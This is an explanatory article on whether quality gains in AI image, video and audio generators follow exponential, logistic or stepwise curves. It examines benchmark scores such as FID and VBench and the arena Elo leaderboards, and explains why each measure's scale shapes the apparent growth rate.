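# Is progress in AI-generated images, video and audio exponential?

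## The claim and the curve shapes it could mean

Generative AI models make pictures, video clips, speech and music from written requests. Image generators reached a wide public in 2022, and generators that make realistic video with sound followed within about three years. People who follow the field often call its progress exponential, meaning that it grows by the same percentage in every equal period, so gains keep getting larger. Others think progress follows an S-curve and has begun to flatten, which implies smaller gains from here.

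Both views appeared in a public exchange in March 2026. In *The Shape of the Thing*, an essay of 12 March, Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, wrote that AI images were now "nearly perfect" and that video "has also seen exponential gains". He showed a series of pictures that image models from 2022 to 2025 had made from the same prompt, "otter on a plane using wifi". He also showed a short mock documentary about that otter test, the first result he got from a ByteDance video model not yet available in the United States. The only fault he noted in it was one mispronounced word. He then plotted four sets of test scores for AI more generally and saw "few signs of slowdown", at least until the scores reached the maximum.

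The blog Splained soon published a reply titled *Large language models are not improving exponentially*. The author wrote that the otters and the clip are not quantitative evidence, and asked how linear or "logistic" (S-shaped) improvement in pictures would look any different. The author objected at greater length to Mollick's four graphs, which all plot percentages. These scores cannot exceed 100%, but an exponential curve keeps rising. Mollick's curve for GDPval, a test in which industry experts compare AI work with that of experienced professionals, doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% around 21 April 2026. Judging by eye, the author thought S-curves fit the scores better.

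The reply also reports that Mollick once posted "Exponential improvements* everywhere" on X, with a note that he "technically" meant a "logistic improvement". The Splained author considers this a large concession, because a logistic curve levels off while an exponential keeps rising.

The reply is right about the pictures, and the way Mollick picks them adds a further difficulty. In a June 2025 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he explained that he shows the best of the first four results. Suppose each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A model that succeeds half the time will produce at least one good otter in 94% of batches of four, and a model that succeeds nine times in ten will do so in 99.99% of them, so the gallery would show almost none of the improvement between them. The gallery does establish an order of quality, but any rising curve would fit it. The images go from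 melted fur at the start of 2022 to an otter with too many fingers by the end of that year, then a photorealistic otter with a strange keyboard in 2023 and excellent photorealism by 2025.

The point about percentages is also correct, but less follows from it. Scores stop at 100% because there are no more questions to get right, and a model can go on improving after that. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, warns against reading a slowdown near the top of a test as proof that AI is "hitting the wall". The four tests also measure knowledge, professional work and puzzle-solving, so even a perfect S-curve on them would neither support nor weaken the claim about video.

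### How the generators work

Most image generators of the early 2020s were diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to real pictures and have a neural network learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from random noise and refines the whole image in each of dozens of steps, guided by the prompt. Flow matching, a newer way of training such models, teaches the network a path from noise to image more directly.

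In spring 2025 OpenAI and Google released image generators in which a language model produces small patches of the picture one after another, much as it writes words. Mollick found these far better at following specific instructions. A video diffusion model removes noise from a whole block of frames at once, which helps an object keep its shape from one frame to the next. Some audio generators remove noise from a compressed representation of the sound, while others predict short units of sound in sequence.

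How fast models improve from year to year depends on how much data and computing power developers use and on what new methods they find. Neither mechanism sets that pace. Researchers have found that error falls in a regular way, called a power law, as computing power increases, but the popular claim is about improvement over time.

### Four curves

Let *y* be the quantity being measured and *t* the time. Equal distances represent equal differences on an ordinary axis but equal ratios on a logarithmic one. The step from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic axis is therefore as tall as the step from 10 to 100.

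| Shape | Formula | On ordinary axes | With a logarithmic vertical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $y = a + bt$ | Straight line | Rises, but less and less steeply |
| Exponential | $y = a e^{kt}$ | Rises more and more steeply | Straight line |
| Logistic | $y = M / (1 + e^{-\alpha(t - t_0)})$ | An S, steepest halfway up | Nearly straight at first, then bends over to flat |
| Exponential with a trend break at time $\tau$ | $y = a e^{k_1 t}$ before $\tau$; $y = a e^{k_1 \tau + k_2 (t - \tau)}$ after | Rises steeply; the break is easy to miss | Two straight lines that meet at an angle |

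Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by a constant factor. An exponential has a constant doubling time of about 0.69 divided by *k*. In the last row, the doubling time changes once, at the break.

The logistic curve has a ceiling, *M*, and a midpoint, $t_0$. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Theodore Modis (2012) states that the curve's growth rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains, or $dy/dt = \alpha y (1 - y/M)$. While *y* is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is practically exponential. The percentage growth rate falls as *y* rises, and by the midpoint it is half what it was at the start.

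An S-curve is hard to tell from the matching exponential early on. When the S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential is 1/(1 − *p*) times as high, a gap of *p*/(1 − *p*) relative to the S-curve. At 5% of the ceiling the gap is about 5%, which ordinary scatter in the data will hide. At 13% the gap is 15%, which Modis thinks is large enough that nobody could still confuse the two. At the midpoint the exponential is twice as high. So a good exponential fit to early data is no evidence against a ceiling, and the same data are very little help in estimating where a ceiling might be.

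Modis, a physicist and forecaster, holds that all natural growth eventually follows a logistic curve. He may be right, but his forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off. In the same chapter, he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within ten years, though he allowed for a later rise as poorer countries built the infrastructure. By 2022, about two thirds of the world's people were online.

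The same progress can also follow different curve shapes depending on the scale used to measure it, which makes Mollick's asterisk look less like a retreat. Suppose a model's score on some test goes from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. The gains shrink each time, as they should on the upper half of an S-curve. Expressed as odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, the same scores are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth. The match is exact because a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% always becomes an exponential when converted to odds. On a logarithmic scale, the odds form a straight line. An Elo rating does roughly the same conversion with votes between two models.

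Lewis argues that a claim of exponential progress needs a scale with equal units and a true zero. Temperature in Celsius has only the first. Going from 1°C to 2°C adds as much heat as going from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is arbitrary. Test scores do not even have equal units. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay that Lewis draws on, describes them as "funhouse-mirror projections" of ability, because the people who build a test decide how many easy and hard tasks to include, and therefore which stretch of progress will look fast. Scores can still show that one model is better than another, but they are a poor guide to how much better.

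The claim that the quality of AI-generated images, video or audio is growing exponentially has no definite meaning until someone names a measure, because there is no unit in which one portrait is twice as good as another. The length of a video clip in seconds and the price of an image both have equal units and a true zero, so a claim that either is changing exponentially can be true or false. However, neither is quite what people mean by quality.

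### The knee

A related claim is that AI media have just passed the "knee" of the curve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to popularize the phrase. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used it for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns "explosive". He marked the knee on a chart with linear axes and illustrated it with a parable about lily pads that double every few days. For months they cover less than 1% of a lake, so the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings (a factor of 128) later the lake is full.

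Modis answers that exponentials have no knees. On a logarithmic axis an exponential is a straight line, so no point on it is special. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) had already plotted a single exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his site The Technium, that wherever the plot ends, the near-vertical stretch lies just before the end.

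For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. On a chart 32 units tall, the line stays in the bottom quarter until year 3, then covers the other three quarters in two years. If the chart is square, the line becomes steeper than 45 degrees a little after year 3. An observer in year 5 would say that growth took off about two years ago.

If we plot ten years of the same quantity, the chart is 1,024 units tall. The line passes 45 degrees shortly after year 7 and leaves the bottom quarter in year 8. The rise from year 3 to year 5, which looked dramatic before, now looks flat and reaches at most 3% of the chart's height. Our observer, now in year 10, would again say that things took off about two years ago, even though the growth rate was 100% a year throughout.

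In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed with Kelly that, mathematically, "an exponential looks the same everywhere", but argued that the knee appears in the effects of the growth. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed how people lived.

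This is a fair point, and it probably describes what many people feel when they see a new video model. A clip with one glaring error in every scene is useless to an advertiser. If the errors halve a few more times, the clip becomes usable or viewers stop noticing that it is artificial, so steady progress comes as a shock. But advertisers and viewers set that threshold, and linear progress would cross it too, as would an S-curve that was about to flatten. The shock therefore isn't evidence of the growth rate before or after it.

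The only kind of knee that growth data can confirm or refute is a trend break. Anyone who claims one has to name a measure and a date, and the measure's slope on a logarithmic axis has to be steeper after that date than before it. For example, it would be a trend break if a video model's clip length doubled every twelve months until 2024 and every six months afterwards. Steady doubling every twelve months would not count, even if the latest clip looked spectacular.

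### Telling the shapes apart

Choosing the curve that fits the data most closely can mislead badly, as a dispute over language models shows. The research group METR estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. METR found that this measure had grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

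That comparison doesn't settle the question, because the two groups fitted their curves differently. METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a 10% miss the same weight whether the horizon is a minute or an hour. Ge and colleagues fitted the raw times, where a few recent models with long horizons dominate the error, and then scored both curves on the raw times. They acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable. They also scored the curves on the same data they had fitted them to. The date of the turning point depended heavily on the choice of statistical model. When they split ability into a basic part and a reasoning part, the midpoint for reasoning moved to June 2026.

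Newer data count against the simple S-curve, which was fitted to data ending in November 2025. A logistic curve past its midpoint can no longer double, but according to Lewis, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 added more to the horizon than all progress up to Opus 4.5, so a single release more than doubled it. Ge and colleagues had said they meant to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one, and the new data support their point.

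Their paper also contains a theorem relevant to any long run of fast progress. Suppose overall ability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve, with the midpoints spread evenly over time. The product grows exponentially at first, then at a falling percentage rate as the components level off one after another, and stops growing after the last one does. Kurzweil has long defended a more optimistic version. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe his "cascade of S-curves", in which every technology saturates but a steeper one always takes over. Modis replies that the cascade as a whole also follows an S-curve. Fisher and Severini think such disagreements stem more from beliefs about the history of technology than from technical knowledge, and the theorem gives some support to their view. Past data on image and video models, as on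 any other technology, can show that new methods have kept arriving but can't settle whether another is on its way.

Prediction is a better test of a curve than closeness of fit. Each curve is fitted to the earlier data, then judged by how well it predicts the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of general AI ability, using eight curves that ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to a handful of early AI models, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the following six months.

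Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so on that measure a straight line means the horizon in hours is growing exponentially, and an upward curve means it is growing faster than exponentially. The other three measures were Epoch AI's own index of many tests, a combined mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. For those three, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This is a testable trend break, with a date (2024, when reasoning models first appeared) and a change of slope. Several smoothly accelerating curves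 predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape or rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect.

None of the four measures covers the quality of generated images, video or audio. Epoch AI describes the three that accelerated as concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train a model on its own successes and failures. It says tasks without such a check may not have sped up in the same way. Judging whether a clip looks natural or a song is good is mostly that kind of task. The acceleration in general AI is therefore weak evidence about media models. Showing that they have sped up too would require dated measurements of their own output, on one unchanged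 scale, from well before and well after the supposed break.

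## Automatic quality scores for images and video

For still images, one automatic score comes close to meeting that requirement. Since 2017, researchers have reported the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of new image generators, mostly on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as "lynx" and "ambulance". The generators scored on ImageNet are research models that draw small pictures of a requested class, usually 256 pixels square. They can't follow a written sentence, and most people have never seen their output. The FID record therefore tracks research methods and is only indirect evidence about the products that people argue about.

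### How FID works

FID compares two sets of images, so a single image has no FID. It uses Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Before assigning a class, the network reduces each picture to 2,048 numbers, called features. The evaluator runs real photographs through the network and calculates the average of each feature, how much it varies, and how it varies with the others, then does the same for a set of generated images, usually 50,000 of them.

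These averages ($\mu$) and covariances ($\Sigma$) define two Gaussians, or bell curves in 2,048 dimensions, one for the real set (*r*) and one for the generated set (*g*). FID is the distance between them:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With only one feature, this reduces to the squared gap between the two averages plus the squared gap between the two standard deviations. If the real images average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and the generated ones average 11 with a standard deviation of 2, the score is 1 + 1 = 2. The first term grows when the generated images are wrong on average, and the second when they vary too little or too much, so a model that draws the same perfect lynx every time does badly. Lower is better, and zero means the averages and covariances match exactly.

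The Gaussians can match even when the images don't. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of two plainly different pentagons of points that have the same average and covariance, so the distance between their Gaussians is zero.

### The record since 2018

The table below combines two comparisons. The scores up to 2022 come from *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), which introduced the DiT model. The later scores come from *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), for which Yang, Geng and colleagues generated new images from each model and scored them all in the same way. Every score is based on 50,000 images. The table is missing some short-lived records, especially from 2023.

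| Date | Model | FID | Sampling protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2018 | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | One pass through the network |
| May 2021 | ADM | 3.94 | 250 steps with guidance, then a second model to enlarge the image |
| Dec 2021 | LDM-4 | 3.60 | 250 steps, guidance 1.5 |
| Feb 2022 | StyleGAN-XL | 2.30 | One pass |
| Dec 2022 | DiT-XL/2 | 2.27 | 250 steps, guidance 1.5 |
| Jun 2024 | MAR-H | 1.56 | 256 steps of 100 sub-steps each, with guidance |
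| Oct 2024 | SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 1.42 | 250 steps, with guidance |
| Apr 2025 | REPA-E | 1.17 | 250 steps, with guidance |
| Oct 2025 | RAE-XL | 1.16 | 50 steps, with guidance |
| Feb 2026 | BAR-L | 1.01 | 256 steps of 4 sub-steps each, with guidance |
| Apr 2026 | pMF-H with FD-loss | 0.72 | One pass; trained on FID itself |

BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Most of the others are diffusion or flow-matching models. MAR-H and BAR-L build a picture piece by piece.

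FID fell by about 1.1 points a year from BigGAN-deep to DiT and by only about 0.4 points a year from DiT to BAR-L. But the percentage decline was about 23% a year in both periods, which halves the score roughly every 2.7 years. A straight line on a logarithmic axis passes within about 20% of every score up to BAR-L, so this appears to be a steady exponential decline in error.

The last row departs from the trend because Yang and colleagues found a practical way to use FID as the training target, which has little to do with better pictures. Earlier attempts estimated the distance from one small batch of images at a time, which made it too noisy to work at scale. The score of 0.72 shows how low FID can go when a model trains for it, so it doesn't belong on the same trend. Two later 2026 papers report higher scores. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports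 1.29 in a single pass, and *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reached 1.11 without training on a Fréchet distance. Neither beats BAR-L, but both need far less computation per image. DiT took 250 steps to reach 2.27, so reaching 1.29 in one pass is a large gain that a chart of the best FID leaves out.

The protocol column matters because guidance can change a model's score. Guidance means running the model with and without the class label and exaggerating the difference, which makes each image more typical of its class and the set less varied. Peebles and Xie's DiT scored 9.62 without guidance, 3.22 at a setting of 1.25 and 2.27 at 1.5. Changing that one setting moved the score more than four years of progress did, so a fair comparison has to let every model use its best setting.

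### The score of real photographs

Zero is not a realistic target, because even real photographs don't reach it. Vashist and colleagues picked ImageNet training photographs at random and scored them as if a model had made them. They got 4.13 with 10,000 photographs, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000. Each score multiplied by the number of photographs gives nearly the same result, about 41,000 to 43,000, so almost the whole score is sampling error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of photographs. Scores from different numbers of images therefore can't be plotted on the same chart. DiT's score of 2.27, for example, becomes 1.92 in Vashist and colleagues' evaluation, which uses 100,000 images.

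A second reference point is the FID of ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs that models don't train on, which Yang and colleagues measured at 1.68. Presumably the validation photographs differ slightly from the training ones, and some of the gap may come from differences in the two teams' software. MAR-H had already scored lower than 1.68 in 2024. So for more than two years, generated images have been closer to ImageNet's training photographs, as measured by FID, than its validation photographs are.

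These floors also change the shape of the curve. If about 0.85 of every score in the table is sampling error, subtracting it leaves 6.10 for BigGAN-deep, 1.42 for DiT and 0.16 for BAR-L. The remaining error falls by about 29% a year in the first period and 50% a year in the second, so progress accelerates rather than following a steady exponential. If we subtract 1.68 instead, the remaining error drops below zero in 2024, and an exponential rate no longer makes sense. These figures are rough because the sampling error isn't exactly the same for every model. But the rate of improvement depends heavily on whether we measure from FID's zero, which is a mathematical convenience.

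### How much of a gain is luck

Most papers train one model and report one FID. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) tested how repeatable that score is by training the same mid-sized flow-matching model 25 times, changing only the random seeds. These seeds determine the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and the noise added during training. Each of the 25 models then generated 10 sets of images from different starting noise, for a total of 250 scores.

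The FID scores ran from 33.59 to 35.69. They are high because the models were trained only briefly and used no guidance. Retraining the model changed FID 3.2 times as much (standard deviation 0.44) as drawing new images from a finished model (0.14). The usual error bar, which comes from redrawing images, therefore misses most of the uncertainty. When Dufour and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, the training noise had the largest effect, followed by the starting weights and then the order of the data.

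Longer training and larger models barely reduced the variation in FID between seeds. Across four model sizes and up to two million training steps, the standard deviation mostly stayed between 1% and 2% of the score, with a median of 1.3%. Tuning the guidance separately for every run roughly halved this, to 0.67%, but also changed which seeds scored best. For the largest model, the luckiest run needed half as much training as the unluckiest to reach the same FID.

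Dufour and colleagues advise treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive, and elsewhere in the paper they suggest a stricter 3–4% for single runs. By either standard, DiT's lead over StyleGAN-XL (2.27 against 2.30) could be luck, and so could RAE-XL's over REPA-E. The long decline from 6.95 to 1.01 is far too large to be luck, even allowing for the fact that a list of records favours lucky runs. But Dufour and colleagues tested only one family of models, and none with scores near 1, where the relative noise could be different.

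### Where FID and people disagree

A steady trend in FID matters only if FID tracks how realistic images look to people. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, tested this on 41 models and four sets of photographs. They showed more than 1,000 paid participants one image at a time, asked whether it was real or generated, and collected 207,000 answers. A model's "human error rate" is the share of its images that people judged wrongly, so a higher rate means more realistic images.

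Except on CIFAR10, a set of tiny, simple pictures, neither FID nor any other common score based on Inception's features correlated strongly with the human error rate. People usually found diffusion models' images the most realistic, but FID often ranked GANs higher. Stein and colleagues ruled out a lack of variety in the diffusion models' images as the explanation and traced much of the problem to the Inception network. When they kept the same distance formula but took the features from DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images, the scores agreed much better with people's judgments.

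This matters for the table because the record holders change from GANs to diffusion models partway down. The tie between StyleGAN-XL and DiT probably hides a real improvement. Vashist and colleagues found such an improvement in 2026 with their own measure, the average distance from each generated image to the most similar real one. It was 76 for StyleGAN-XL and 58 for DiT, although their FIDs were nearly equal.

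More recently, FID seems to have erred in the other direction, showing progress that other measures don't. Yang and colleagues scored the same images with six recognition networks, divided each result by the score of the validation photographs, and averaged the six ratios to get a measure they call FDr⁶. Real photographs score 1 by definition. REPA-E, from April 2025, scores 3.04. The newer RAE-XL and BAR-L have better FIDs but slightly worse FDr⁶ scores, at 3.26 and 3.57. Vashist and colleagues likewise found several fast generators that had lower FIDs than DiT but produced images that were less realistic by the team's measure and covered less of ImageNet's variety. So the last stretch of the straight line, where FID falls from 1.17 to 1.01, may not reflect any visible improvement.

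Training experiments show that a model can get a better FID without producing better images. When Yang and colleagues trained a small generator on Inception's features, its FID dropped from 3.31 to 0.81. Training it on DINOv2's features raised FID to 4.89, yet the pictures had better-formed objects. In a stress test, they optimised two Inception-based scores as hard as they could. The resulting model had an FID of 2.09, better than DiT's, but produced images with unnatural colours and obvious flaws.

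They also asked 17 people to compare grids of nine images without knowing where the images came from, and collected 2,929 votes. Their best generator had an FID of 0.77, less than half the validation photographs' 1.68, but the voters still preferred the photographs. Although the panel was small, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an FID below 1.68 means generated images are better than real ones.

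### Other scores for images

The best-known alternative to FID is CMMD, introduced in *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024). The paper argues that Inception copes poorly with the varied scenes that text-to-image models draw, that its features don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and that FID needs too many images. CMMD takes its features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It then compares how similar images are within each set, real and generated, with how similar they are across the two sets. The difference is zero if both sets have the same distribution. The paper says this method needs no assumption about the shape of the data and gives reliable results from fewer images.

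Some researchers have adopted CMMD. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) calls it "the modern standard" and uses only 2,000 images per score, but adds that it penalizes any method that deliberately generates more varied images than the training set contains. The newer scores also don't always rank the same method first. In *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026), the proposed method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine comparisons but the best CMMD in only eight.

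FID is still used in large part because none of these alternatives has its long history. There is also little reason to expect them to show the same growth rate as FID. From SiT-XL/2, a flow-matching model from early 2024, to REPA-E fifteen months later, FID fell by 45% and FDr⁶ by 64%, even though both were computed on the same images.

### Scores for video

Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), introduced in 2018, applies FID's formula to video clips. It replaces Inception with I3D, a network trained to recognize human actions in short videos, so the features describe movement as well as appearance. The evaluator fits one Gaussian to real clips and another to generated ones, and a lower score is better. Like FID, FVD depends on a single network and on the number of samples. It also depends on the clip length, frame rate and set of real videos the evaluator chooses. Researchers have made these choices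 in many different ways, so FVD has no record comparable to the ImageNet table.

VBench, a set of tests from late 2023, gives every model the same prompts and scores the resulting clips on 16 criteria. Seven measure quality, such as whether a subject keeps its appearance, whether the picture flickers and whether anything moves. The other nine check how well the clip matches the prompt, such as whether it has the right objects, colours and positions. Separate programs score each criterion. Quality counts for four fifths of the total score, which is a percentage.

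The Chinese company Alibaba published quality scores for several video models alongside its Wan 2.1 model in early 2025. The mid-2024 versions of Kling and Runway's Gen-3 scored 81.9% and 82.3%. Tencent's HunyuanVideo and OpenAI's Sora, both from the end of that year, scored 83.2% and 84.3%, and Wan 2.1 scored 86.2%. These five well-known models span about eight months, and their scores are within 4.4 points of each other. That period is too short to distinguish a straight line from an exponential or an S-curve.

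The scoring method also partly explains the narrow spread. Several of the quality measures reward stability, and a clip in which almost nothing happens is very stable. Early models could therefore score high on stability, which left later models little room to improve on them. A model that progresses from generating a gently swaying portrait to generating a convincing fight scene may gain a point or two, or even lose some.

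If the leading VBench scores stopped rising near the top of the scale, we could conclude that the best models no longer differ much on those 16 points, or that the scoring programs can't detect the remaining differences. Video could still be improving in other ways, because VBench gives no credit for sound or longer clips, and whether a clip obeys physics has to be tested separately. Generated clips could also still be worse than real footage. On ImageNet, generated images matched real photographs on FID in 2024, but people could still see the difference two years later.

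## Blind preference votes

Arenas use human judges instead of a scoring network. A voter sees two models' results for the same prompt, without the models' names, and picks the better one. Once there are enough votes, the operator fits a rating for every model to all the votes together.

Two companies run large arenas for generated media. Arena (2026) began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was called LMArena until early 2026. Its text-to-video board of 1 December 2026 ranks 51 models based on 983,988 votes. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks commercial AI services, keeps separate boards for images, video, speech and music. *Music Arena* (2025), which proposes an open arena for songs, argues that arena scores are more consistent than those from one-off listening tests because every model is judged under the same protocol by the same pool of voters.

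### Points, odds and percentages

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each generator a positive strength *s* and assumes that generator A beats generator B with probability $s_A/(s_A + s_B)$. The Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength, plus a constant that the operator chooses. The probability that the higher-rated model wins then depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

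$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\text{gap}/400}}$$

On Arena's December board, Google's Veo 3.1 with audio has 1364 points, and the leader, Google's newer Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, has 1541. With a gap of 177 points, the newer model should win about 73% of votes between the two ($1/(1 + 10^{-177/400}) \approx 0.73$), or odds of 2.8 to 1.

The odds equal $10^{\text{gap}/400}$, so they double with every 120 points and grow tenfold with every 400. If the best model gains the same number of points each year, its odds against any fixed older model grow exponentially, while its share of the votes approaches 100%. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rates 165 models on one scale and lists their release dates, so it shows both trends. The table compares the best model released by each September, up to 2026, with OpenAI's DALL·E 2.

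| By September | Best model so far | Rating | Odds against DALL·E 2 | Predicted share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 542 | 1 | 50% |
| 2023 | DALL·E 3 | 776 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 2024 | FLUX.1 Pro | 890 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 2025 | Seedream 4.0 | 1028 | 16 | 94% |
| 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 | 43 | 98% |

Progress in image models looks exponential when the votes are reported as odds, but seems to be levelling off when they are reported as shares. Both are valid descriptions of the same votes.

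Odds of 43 to 1 measure how consistently voters prefer the newer model, not how much better its pictures are. If one model leaves a faint smear in the corner of every portrait and another doesn't, the gap in their ratings will be enormous if every voter notices the smear, even though the portraits hardly differ. The 98% is also partly an inference. The fit can produce it by chaining together votes on pairs of models closer in age, assuming that a single number per model is enough to predict every match.

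Percentages of a rating are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary. Arena credits the best open video model, MiniMax H3, with "95% of the frontier score" because its rating of 1456 is about 95% of the leader's 1541. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, all the predictions would stay the same, but the figure would drop to 84%. The 85-point gap predicts that MiniMax H3 would win 38% of its votes against the leader. Fitting an exponential to the ratings would be a mistake for the same reason, since the growth rate would depend on the constant the operator picked.

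### Images

Fifteen models on the Artificial Analysis image board set a new record when they came out, counting DALL·E 2 as the first. A straight line through them rises about 165 points a year, which multiplies the odds by 2.6 a year and doubles them roughly every nine months. Every record is within 60 points of the line except Midjourney v6, from December 2023, which is 104 points above it. Steady exponential growth in the odds therefore describes these four years fairly well.

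Over shorter periods it's a poor one. In the table, the yearly gains are 234, 114, 138 and 167 points, which looks like a fast start, a lull and a steady pick-up. If we measure each December instead, the gains are 326 points in 2023, 41 in 2024 and 190 in 2025. Records arrive in jumps, so each year's gain depends on the month we measure from. The board also has only nine models from before 2024 and no version of Midjourney before v6, so a fuller list would probably make the 2023 leap look more gradual.

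Arena's own image series is shorter. The leader had 1264 points on 16 December 2025 in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) and 1240 on 12 January in LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2026). Both boards give only developers' names, but the leader was evidently OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, which OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), a copy of the boards that names the models, put first in February with 1248. By 3 June, a newer OpenAI model led Arena's overall board with 1384, 104 points ahead of the runner-up and 142 ahead of GPT Image 1.5. That is one flat stretch and one large step, from which no curve follows. (Arena also publishes a board for art prompts alone, with ratings fitted separately, so its later figures can't extend this series.)

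Four generations of OpenAI's models appear on both companies' boards, so the boards can be checked against each other. The newest of these models on Arena's June board is presumably GPT Image 2.

| Model | Release date | Arena | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Sep 2023 | 968 | 776 |
| GPT Image 1 | Apr 2025 | 1115 | 1010 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | Dec 2025 | 1242 | 1105 |
| GPT Image 2 | Apr 2026 | 1384 | 1171 |

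The total gain is similar on both arenas, at 416 points on Arena and 395 on Artificial Analysis, but only Arena shows a sharp acceleration. OpenAI's pace there was 93 points a year up to GPT Image 1, then about 190, then 426. On Artificial Analysis, the corresponding rates were 148, 143 and 198, which is close to steady. The two arenas use different prompts, voters and opponents, and the models' quality settings may differ too. A claim based on one arena that image progress is speeding up needs checking against the other.

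### Video

For video, the longest run of dated leaderboards comes from Arena. It starts with LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) and continues with the leaderboards Arena published in January, March and May. OpenEnvision Lab's copy supplies the February leaderboard and, together with the vote counts, shows who the early leaders were.

| Date | Leading model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Dec 2025 | A version of Veo 3.1 (Google) | 1386 ± 14 |
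| 27 Jan 2026 | Veo 3.1, level with Sora 2 Pro (OpenAI) | 1370 ± 14 |
| Feb 2026 | Veo 3.1 in high resolution | 1392 ± 15 |
| 6 Mar 2026 | A version of Veo 3.1 | 1381 ± 16 |
| 12 May 2026 | Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 1457 ± 9 |
| 1 Dec 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 1541 |

The first four rows are versions of one model, and their margins of error overlap, so the apparent dip in January isn't a real decline. Ratings jumped in spring. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported preliminary ratings of 1,460 for Seedance 2.0 and 1,444 for Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0, both far above any Google or OpenAI model then on the leaderboard.

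A straight line through the five boards with exact dates rises 178 points a year, which multiplies the odds by 2.8 annually. But it misses each of the first four boards by 17 to 26 points, more than their margins of error. Steps fit better, with no change for three months, a rise of 76 points by May, and a further rise of 84 by December. With only three leading models in a year, though, almost any rising curve is possible, and projecting the annual rate forward would mean extrapolating from two rises.

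Even the relative size of the two steps is uncertain. The latest board, from December, rates all three leaders together. It gives Veo 3.1 with audio 1364 points, Seedance 2.0 1480 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 1541, so the first step is 116 points and the second only 61. Seedance 2.0 had gained 23 points since May, while HappyHorse had lost 7. The steps grow slightly when measured from old snapshots, but on the December board the second is just over half the size of the first. The December board is the safer guide because a single fit produced all three ratings.

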